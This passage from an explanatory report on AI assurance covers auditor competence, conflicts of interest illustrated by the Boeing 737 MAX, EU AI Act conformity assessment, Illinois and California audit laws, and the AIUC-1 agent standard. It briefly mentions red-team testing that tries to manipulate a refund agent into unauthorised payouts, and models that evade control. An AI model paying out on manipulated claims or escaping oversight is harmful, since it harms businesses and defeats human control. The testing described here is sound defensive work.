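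These minimums are low for technical work. An auditor could meet them without having trained or tested a model, which may be acceptable for checking a company's procedures but is not enough for judging the truck's neural network. A team leader normally has to train on three AI audits under an experienced AI auditor, but for a transition period of up to two years, three audits of information security management systems can replace them.

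To remain impartial, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". Auditors may point out that a process has room for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. They may teach public courses if the content is generic.

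ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids certification bodies from outsourcing audits. A body without a machine-learning specialist can contract an individual expert, who works under an auditor's direction, but it can't pass the technical part of an audit to a testing firm.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars the people who carried out an audit from granting the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that whoever reviews the audit report must meet the same competence criteria as the auditors. The person who signs off the decision can have more general knowledge if someone else did the review. This review is weaker in later years, because a certification body may keep a certificate in force on the lead auditor's conclusion alone if the audit finds no major problem.

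### How far accreditation has got

The best-known counterparts of UKAS in this field are the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the US and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. All three review a certification body's documents and watch its auditors at work. ANAB's requirements include ISO/IEC 42006, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001* page.

Canada's accreditation body accredited the firm MHM Advisory while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, relying on what it had learned from a pilot, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). In September 2025, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to accreditation and 12 more applying. BSI was the first to succeed, with accreditation from both UKAS and RvA, as BSI (2025) announced that November. ANAB accredited the German certifier DQS in February 2026, according to DQS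 (2026), and BSI (2026) announced its own ANAB accreditation in March. ISOQAR and LRQA now have UKAS accreditation too.

All of these accreditations are for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Publicity is often less precise. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management* (2026) describes the result as independent assurance that companies' "AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks", which a reader could easily take to mean that someone had tested the systems.

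Certification of AI products is much less developed than certification of AI management systems. The Canadian pilot included reviews of individual AI products along the lines of ISO/IEC 17065, but the accreditation that followed was only for management systems. One of the pilot's lessons was that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, so in higher-risk settings certifiers should combine it with a sector scheme that has testable criteria.

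Accredited certificates for individual auditors are newer still. PECB (2026) says that in August it became the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems.

### Putting together a team

Each established profession covers part of the work. A safety engineer can calculate the truck's stopping distance and the failure rate it must meet, but may accept a 99.9% detection score without asking where the test images came from. A machine-learning specialist would notice that they came from the same warehouse as the training images, but might not realise that a score per image is weak evidence of the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

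A security tester might persuade the refund agent to pay out on a false claim, but a list of successful attacks doesn't show how often the agent refuses honest customers. An auditor can establish that the retailer ran its tests before each release and that a manager approved the results, but someone else has to judge whether the tests were any good.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) wrote *Going pro?* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the US. They interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical knowledge, knowledge of law and policy, and risk management experience. They also agreed that one person is unlikely to have all three in depth, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists.

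The specialists still have to understand each other. A lawyer may know that a rule forbids unfair treatment, but someone has to turn that rule into something an engineer can measure. Expertise also goes out of date. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for other generative models, so a team that has tested chatbots for years may still need to learn new methods to assess the refund agent.

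Hiring such a team is hard for the UK's specialist assurance firms, most of which are very small. Research for the UK government found that providers mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. A small firm can bring in experts for each job, but it needs at least one permanent employee who knows enough to choose them and question their work.

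Nearly all of the interviewees in *Going pro?* saw some benefit in certification or accreditation, but they doubted how much it would achieve. Clients often can't tell a demanding certificate from one that merely looks good. Experienced evaluators have little reason to take an exam, so a certificate might mark its holder as a beginner. Some interviewees also criticised ISO/IEC 42001 because a company can comply with parts of it with either minimal or enormous effort.

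Fifteen interviews are enough to reveal these worries but too few to show which qualifications produce better assessments. Many interviewees also thought their own organisation was the best to run certification, which is a reason to give slightly less weight to their enthusiasm for it.

### The UK's plans to raise quality

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three measures it could support to improve the quality of assurance: professional certification or registration of individuals, a quality mark for particular methods such as bias audits, and accreditation of firms.

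The government chose to start with certifying individuals because certifying methods can be slow and expensive. It cited the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average. Certifying a method might also give the impression that experts agree on it when they don't, and discourage firms from changing it as they learn more.

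The government had doubts about accreditation because there were too few standards to accredit against, and those available were narrow in scope. Those doubts have been partly answered, since accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is now available and the first accredited certificates for auditors have been issued. But a firm that wants accreditation for judging whether an AI refund agent treats customers correctly still has no comparable standard to work to.

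Work on an AI assurance profession has moved more slowly. In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering practitioners, a skills framework and a statement of what information assessors need from clients. techUK's *One year on* reports that the code, the skills framework and the information requirements were still in preparation a year after the roadmap.

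A voluntary code will have little effect on a firm that never signs it. Two interviewees in *Going pro?* wanted regulators to be able to act against assessors who break professional norms. BSI also sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in the rules it is helping to write, though good rules would be hard to write without experienced certifiers.

### Where conflicts of interest come from

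Most certification bodies depend on fees from the organisations they assess. The client chooses the certifier and can switch to another after an unwelcome result. If a five-person firm earns 40% of its income from one retailer, two people could lose their jobs if the firm refuses that retailer a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows client fees but requires the certification body to examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality.

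Groves and colleagues define a third party more strictly, as a reviewer with no contract with the organisation under review. By that definition, most commercial "third-party" assurance is second-party.

A firm that certifies a client it has advised has to judge its own work. If a consultancy writes the retailer's procedure for monitoring refunds and its auditors later find the procedure inadequate, they have to tell the client that it paid for bad advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore bars certification bodies from management system consultancy. It recognises a two-year gap as a safeguard when a consultant later joins the certifier or a related company gave the advice. Referrals create a subtler version of the problem, and NABCB's checklist lists sales commissions as a possible threat to impartiality. A certifier may not suggest that using a particular consultant will make certification easier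 or cheaper.

These rules apply only to bodies that have or want accreditation. An unaccredited firm can advise and certify the same client in the same month. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, quoted by Sartoretto, warns about cheap certificates from such firms. MHM competes with them, but the warning is reasonable because nobody independent has checked how these firms work.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. The UK's AI Security Institute is a public body, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17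 days. A government prompted that interruption, but a developer could also withhold access from an evaluator whose last report embarrassed it. An evaluator that knows this may soften a finding without being asked, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

### How independence eroded at Boeing

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on assessors who depend on the company they assess. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. The authorised representatives who checked Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees.

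The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, contributed to both accidents.

There were warning signs before the first crash. One authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of a congressional investigation. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, whereas federal guidelines are based on a four-second response. Boeing withheld this result, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports, and no rule required it to tell the FAA. The investigators also found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts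 "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* blames "regulatory capture", where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Democratic staff wrote that report, but an audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, supports much of the diagnosis. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the delegation arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were adequately independent. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Its engineers also struggled to combine certification work with overseeing Boeing, and their office had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

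The auditors nevertheless concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A reviewer who checked only whether each step had taken place could have approved the file. The useful evidence was how people handled bad news, specifically who heard about the pilot's 10-second response time and what managers did when their experts objected.

An AI assessor can look for the same signs. If the truck manufacturer's own staff run all the detection tests, the assessor should ask for the failed and abandoned runs as well as the final results, and speak to the testers without their managers present. The assessor's own firm needs similar scrutiny. If its sales director can persuade a reviewer to downgrade a finding, formally separating auditors from decision-makers does little to protect the firm's independence.

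### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for dependence on fees is to let someone other than the client choose the assessor. A regulator could appoint assessors and pay them from a levy on the industry. Clients could then no longer pick a firm that understands their technology, and the regulator would need staff who can tell good assessors from bad ones. A simpler measure is to limit how much of a provider's income comes from any one client. A large certification body can easily comply, but the limit could shut out a new firm with only three customers.

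Separating advice from certification further limits the already small number of experts available to certify a system. Companies often hire the people who know most about testing AI agents as advisers, and each advisory job bars them from certifying that client for a while. The separation is probably still worthwhile for certification, because outsiders rely on the result. A developer that only wants help finding faults before release doesn't need the same separation.

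Contracts can deal with some of the Boeing problems. A provider can require the client to disclose unfavourable test results, and can reserve the right to publish its findings or report a serious danger to a regulator. Some clients will refuse and hire a less demanding firm. The provider's technical staff should be able to take an objection directly to whoever makes the certification decision, and managers who overrule them should have to record why. This slows decisions, but it leaves evidence that an accreditation body can inspect.

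A legal right of access is the lasting solution for evaluators who rely on developers' goodwill. Creating that right takes legislation, and a national law may not apply to a developer in another country. A published agreement with the developer is quicker to arrange and at least lets others see if the developer withdraws access.

Another option is to duplicate some of the work. After concerns about production quality, the FAA restricted Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual new planes are safe to operate. FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September 2025 Boeing and the FAA would issue certificates in alternating weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the FAA compared eight months of results, found them similar, and restored Boeing's authority for all planes of both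 types in July 2026.

An accreditation body or a large customer could do the same by having a second team repeat a sample of an AI provider's tests. It would pay twice for that sample, and agreement between the teams would show only that the first had applied the method properly. The comparison at Boeing likewise covered only how well the factory built each plane. MCAS was part of the design, so a plane built exactly to specification would still have had the fault.

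## What the law requires assessors to check

A competent and independent provider also needs to know what the law requires, because an assessment that satisfies a customer may have no legal effect. The EU regulates AI systems according to their use and lets most developers assess their own systems. Illinois requires outside audits, but only of companies that build the largest models, while California has focused on the auditors.

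| Law | Who faces assessment | Who assesses | Against what | From when | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, sensitive uses (Annex III) | Developers of high-risk systems | The developer, or a notified body for some biometric systems | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No lawful sale; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
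| EU AI Act, regulated products (Annex I, Section A) | Manufacturers of products with high-risk AI | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | The AI Act and the product law together | 2 August 2028 | As above |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent third party, every year | The Act's duties and the developer's own safety framework | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
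| California SB 813 | Auditors who want official designation | A state agency | Criteria that the agency must develop | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No designation, or loss of it |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | The same agency, through a registry | Rules on independence, competence and reports | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |

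### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU law requires a third party to assess. The Act calls the company that develops a system its "provider", a term unrelated to "assurance provider".

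Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then have a grace period as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

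The Act's requirements cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer also needs a quality management system. The Act has no equivalent of the safety integrity level (SIL) table in IEC 61508. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on a system's error rate but disagree about whether the system is lawful.

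### Internal control or a notified body

Most developers of Annex III systems will follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. This is a first-party assessment, so nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

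Annex VII describes the alternative, in which the developer applies to a notified body, an assurance provider that an EU member state has designated for this work. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the model's parameters only if other reasonable checks have proved insufficient.

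If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for an Annex III system. If the body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and the developer can't put the system on the market by this route. If the system fails because of its training data, the developer has to retrain it before applying again.

Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, need the Annex VII procedure. Their developers can choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that cover the requirements. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. For every other use in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, the Act requires internal control.

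The Act therefore creates less compulsory work for assurance providers than people tend to think. The developer of a recruitment tool can still hire an outside assessor, and might be wise to, but the assessor's report has no special legal status. The developer remains responsible, and a market surveillance authority can disagree with both of them and order the developer to correct the system or withdraw it from the market.

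### Becoming a notified body

An assurance provider that wants this status applies to an authority in its own member state. Accreditation is optional, but if the application includes an accreditation certificate, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to the designation instead of two months.

A notified body must be independent of the developer and the developer's competitors, and may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its assessments. It can subcontract parts of the work if the developer agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the result. ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter and bans outsourcing audits. Notified bodies that breach their duties face the same maximum fines as developers.

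The Commission publishes a list of notified bodies and the tasks each may carry out. Buyers should check the entry for the AI Act specifically, because a notified body for lifts or pressure vessels may have no designation for biometric AI.

### AI inside products that EU law already regulates

Annex I of the AI Act divides regulated products into two sections. Section A includes medical devices, lifts and toys. The manufacturer of a high-risk product in this section follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. The assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate assessment. For instance, a notified body that examines a tumour-detection system under the medical device rules would also check its training data and human oversight under the AI Act.

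Some product laws let manufacturers avoid assessment by a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. For high-risk AI, they can use that option only if they have also applied harmonised standards that cover all of the AI Act's requirements.

The AI Act's requirements mostly don't apply directly to products in Section B, which include cars, aircraft, trains and ships. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take them into account in its rules for those industries, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out. An assessor of an aircraft system will therefore find the AI requirements in aviation law once they are adopted.

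### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a developer that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary. If the standard covers data quality but not human oversight, the developer has to demonstrate the oversight separately.

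Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee. Their draft prEN 18286, on the quality management system that the Act requires, was the first to reach public enquiry, the stage when national standards bodies comment and vote, in October 2025. Delays to the standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The delays also affect who does the assessing, because a developer of face recognition must go to a notified body if there are no harmonised standards or Commission specifications to apply.

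A draft standard gives no presumption of conformity, however widely companies use it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give one either, because that standard lets an organisation choose its own objectives for AI, whereas the Act sets requirements to protect people's health, safety and rights.

Harmonised standards are therefore close to being part of the law, though private organisations write them in committees that few outsiders can follow. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November). She can't force the Commission to act, but assessors would benefit from more openness, because a record of why a committee chose a requirement helps them interpret it in unusual cases.

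### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that achieves the same abilities with less computation needs no audit. The audit duty applies only to frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

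The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. From the same date, each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, and protects the model's parameters from theft.

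An auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer could write modest commitments, keep them all and receive a clean report for a dangerous model. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. Readers may learn more from this assessment, because it gives the auditor a reason to find out how managers treated unwelcome test results.

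The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't expressly mention running tests on the model or interviewing staff, so auditors should put both in their contracts.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. But no state body licenses auditors, and the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act also does not specifically ban auditors from auditing a company they have recently advised. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, such an audit would be considered a threat to impartiality.

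Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can sue over the violations it describes, or over a failure to have an audit at all. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

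### IVOs and registered auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. The first, SB 813, creates the official status of independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending an IVO (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

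Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as payment doesn't depend on the findings. The IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence.

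SB 813 expressly leaves developers free to operate without an audit, so nobody has to hire an IVO, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements". An audit may still help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so the developer can use it as evidence that it took care but does not gain immunity.

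From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state first. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system in order to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures how often a camera misses people would probably fall outside the definition, unless its work formed part of such an audit.

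Applicants for registration must list their certifications, the standards they use and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They don't have to pass an exam or hold any particular certificate. Registration is therefore weaker evidence of competence than accreditation, and the state must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Registered auditors must follow conduct rules. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who had a significant role at the client in the subject being audited during the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed that rule. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, after a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

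The report must state what the auditor failed to assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. Without this, a reader couldn't tell a clean result from an incomplete one. The auditor must also describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies' auditors from recommending specific solutions, so a firm that does both this audit and certification for one client should keep the two jobs separate.

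Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards. This avoids duplicate rules for accounting firms, but those standards give little guidance on how to judge the quality of a neural network's test data. California's accountancy board, rather than the AI registry, would investigate complaints against these accountants.

California has also begun to require some audits. Another new law, SB 1119, provides for independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). WilmerHale counts California as the third state with an IVO law, after Connecticut and Virginia, but *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law "first-in-the-nation".

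### Arguments over the state laws

The Illinois law passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said she wanted safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Governor Pritzker argued that states had to act because the federal government was unwilling to.

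In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models, with powers to block or reverse a release, and took the FAA as the example to follow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the essay. Compulsory testing would fill the main gap in the Illinois law, which requires an audit of compliance but leaves the testing to the developer's framework. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that such a system also needs a regulator with enough experts to check the assessors.

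Disagreement over the California laws centred on who was ready to assess AI systems. Supporters such as the Alliance for Secure AI argued that the state had no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that the two bills would supply them. Industry groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, describing the AI auditing market as "virtually non-existent". They wanted certified professionals, bound by clear standards, before anyone relied on their reports.

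Both sides saw the same shortage. The industry groups were right that compulsory audits would be premature if nobody could judge the auditors. But few firms will invest in training and accreditation until customers or laws create demand. AB 1405 makes auditors answerable for misconduct, but it can't create technical standards. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

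TechNet objected that SB 813, alongside similar plans in Ohio and Connecticut, might leave companies facing several incompatible sets of best practices. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. Legislators then dropped the commission and its two levels of safety standard. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups and, where practicable, align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits done for similar purposes.

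Those changes address much of the industry's case, and a voluntary scheme creates less conflict between states than a compulsory one. They also weaken the supporters' case, because the earlier bill would have defined for IVOs what counted as exceeding the legal minimum, whereas the final law lets each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods. Until the agency publishes its criteria, nobody knows how much IVO designation will prove.

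### The White House accord and Congress

Federal policy has so far favoured voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed an accord that WilmerHale describes as favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight. One critic objected that the accord doesn't define a qualified assessor. That critic sells such assessments and could profit from a suitable definition, but without one, a developer can choose a weak assessor and still appear to have kept its promise. Since the accord is voluntary, it also creates no legal penalty for failing an assessment.

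A proposal in Congress would do much more. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. The draft, which has no legal force, would create a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that could license and discipline IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO every six months to check their compliance and judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The IVO would have access to staff and documents.

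Unlike the Illinois Act, the draft would require assessors to check whether the framework is good enough, not only whether the developer followed it. If Congress passed such a law, a developer might not need two sets of audits, because the Illinois Act lets the state accept compliance with a federal law that requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports.

### How the rules apply to the truck

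In the EU, the truck counts as machinery, so its manufacturer needs to read the AI Act and machinery law together. The original AI Act listed machinery in Section A of Annex I. The manufacturer should check where the amended Annex I lists machinery and not rely on guides written before July 2026, because the amendment changed more than the dates. If machinery is now in Section B, the truck's AI requirements will come through machinery law instead of directly from the AI Act.

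The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If the truck's camera network triggers the emergency brake, it performs a safety function. Whether it is self-evolving is less clear. The manufacturer could argue that a network frozen before release no longer evolves, while an authority might reply that it learned its behaviour. The manufacturer should settle this with a notified body early, because the answer also affects the network's status under the AI Act. If machinery is in Section A and the network needs third-party assessment, the network is a high-risk system from 2 August 2028.

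The design with a certified laser scanner is simpler both legally and technically. The camera performs no safety function in this design, so it is probably not a safety component unless a later update lets it override the scanner.

None of the Illinois or California laws described here requires an audit of the truck, because its manufacturer trains a small image network and is not a frontier developer.

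### How the rules apply to the refund agent

The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as Mondaq notes, but not ordinary customer service. The retailer therefore doesn't need a conformity assessment, whether by internal control or by a notified body. It would need one if it let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness to decide who could pay in instalments. Having the agent check for false refund claims would not make it high-risk, because the credit entry in Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

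The agent must meet the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. An assessor can check the notice quickly, but should also check less common cases, such as an email reply or a conversation that an employee starts and the agent finishes.

The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often the agent refuses honest customers. Consumer law still requires the retailer to pay the refunds it owes, and the retailer may want evidence that it does. To get it, the retailer would have to commission a voluntary assessment and agree the pass mark itself.

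The company that developed the underlying language model has separate duties. The EU Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by simulating attacks, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. In Illinois, the same company may be a large frontier developer that needs an annual audit. The retailer can use the published version of that audit as evidence about its supplier, but the audit concerns catastrophes and internal controls, so it provides almost no information about mistaken refunds.

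California doesn't require the retailer to hire an IVO, and the refund agent isn't a companion chatbot. But from 2029, if the retailer commissions an audit of the controls that state privacy law requires for the agent, it will have to choose a registered auditor.

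## Agreeing the scope, the standard and the access to evidence

If the retailer commissions a voluntary assessment of the refund agent, the retailer and the assurance provider must first agree what to examine, which standard to apply and what evidence the provider can use. Even where an audit is compulsory, as in Illinois, the parties settle much of this in the contract. A provider that gets these decisions wrong can run every test correctly and still miss the part of the system that causes harm.

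### The object of the assessment

An assessor can examine an organisation, a development process, a model, a complete system in use or a person, but a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

| Object | Example | What a reader can conclude from a certificate | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The retailer's AI management system, under ISO/IEC 42001 | The retailer has policies, roles and records for managing AI, and mostly follows them | Whether the refund agent works properly |
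| Development process | The truck manufacturer's procedure for collecting images, training networks and approving releases | Engineers followed the procedure on the projects that the assessor sampled | Whether the resulting network detects people reliably enough |
| Model | The language model that the retailer rents | How one version behaved in stated tests | How it behaves with the retailer's instructions, payment tool and customers |
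| Complete system in use | The truck, with its camera, software and brakes, in one warehouse | The system met stated requirements in stated operating conditions | How it performs elsewhere or after a change |
| Person | An engineer with an AI auditor's certificate | The engineer met the entry requirements and passed an exam | Whether a particular audit by that engineer is sound |

Some assessments cover more than one object. Kim and colleagues' framework scores both the development process and its results. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, and interview questions to check whether those people met their responsibilities.

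Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part as if it represented the whole. They describe four forms, all of which could occur at the retailer. The retailer might submit its public chat agent for assessment while call-centre staff use a second version with a higher refund limit. It might connect a new payment tool a week after the audit. Each component might pass its own test, yet the assembled agent might approve many small refunds that add up to a large fraud. Or the chat window might be secure while the password for editing the agent's instructions is stored in a shared document.

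For companies that build the most advanced models, the paper therefore recommends auditing the whole company, including its unreleased models, computing hardware and decision-making. A retailer's customers need a narrower audit that covers the complete refund agent, with its actual configuration and connections.

### Choosing among voluntary schemes

A provider should start from the claim that readers want to rely on, then look for a scheme that fits it. The scheme's requirements must be specific enough for a system to fail them. The provider should also consider who checks the assessors, how often the assessors return and whether the intended readers accept the result. ISO/IEC 42001 suits a claim about an organisation, while DNV's recommended practice, DNV-RP-0671, suits a claim about a system that contains AI.

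If no scheme fits, the provider and client can write their own criteria, as long as they publish them with the result. The retailer will probably have to do this for wrongful refusals, because consumer law and its own refund policy determine which customers are entitled to a refund.

### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, also owns AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. One of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR, according to AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M*.

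The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy service listing, it has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. A control is a measure that limits a risk, such as a cap on payments.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses an unauthorised refund by an AI agent as its example. The company first provides evidence that the agent can use only approved tools (control D003.1), that its transactions are limited in rate or size (D003.2) and that the system logs each tool use (D003.3). It can add human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4). A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job (D004.1). The report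 records the pass criteria, the findings, any repairs and the retest. The company that uses the agent, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

This is a sensible way to assess protection against fraud. But nothing in the example tests whether honest customers get their refunds.

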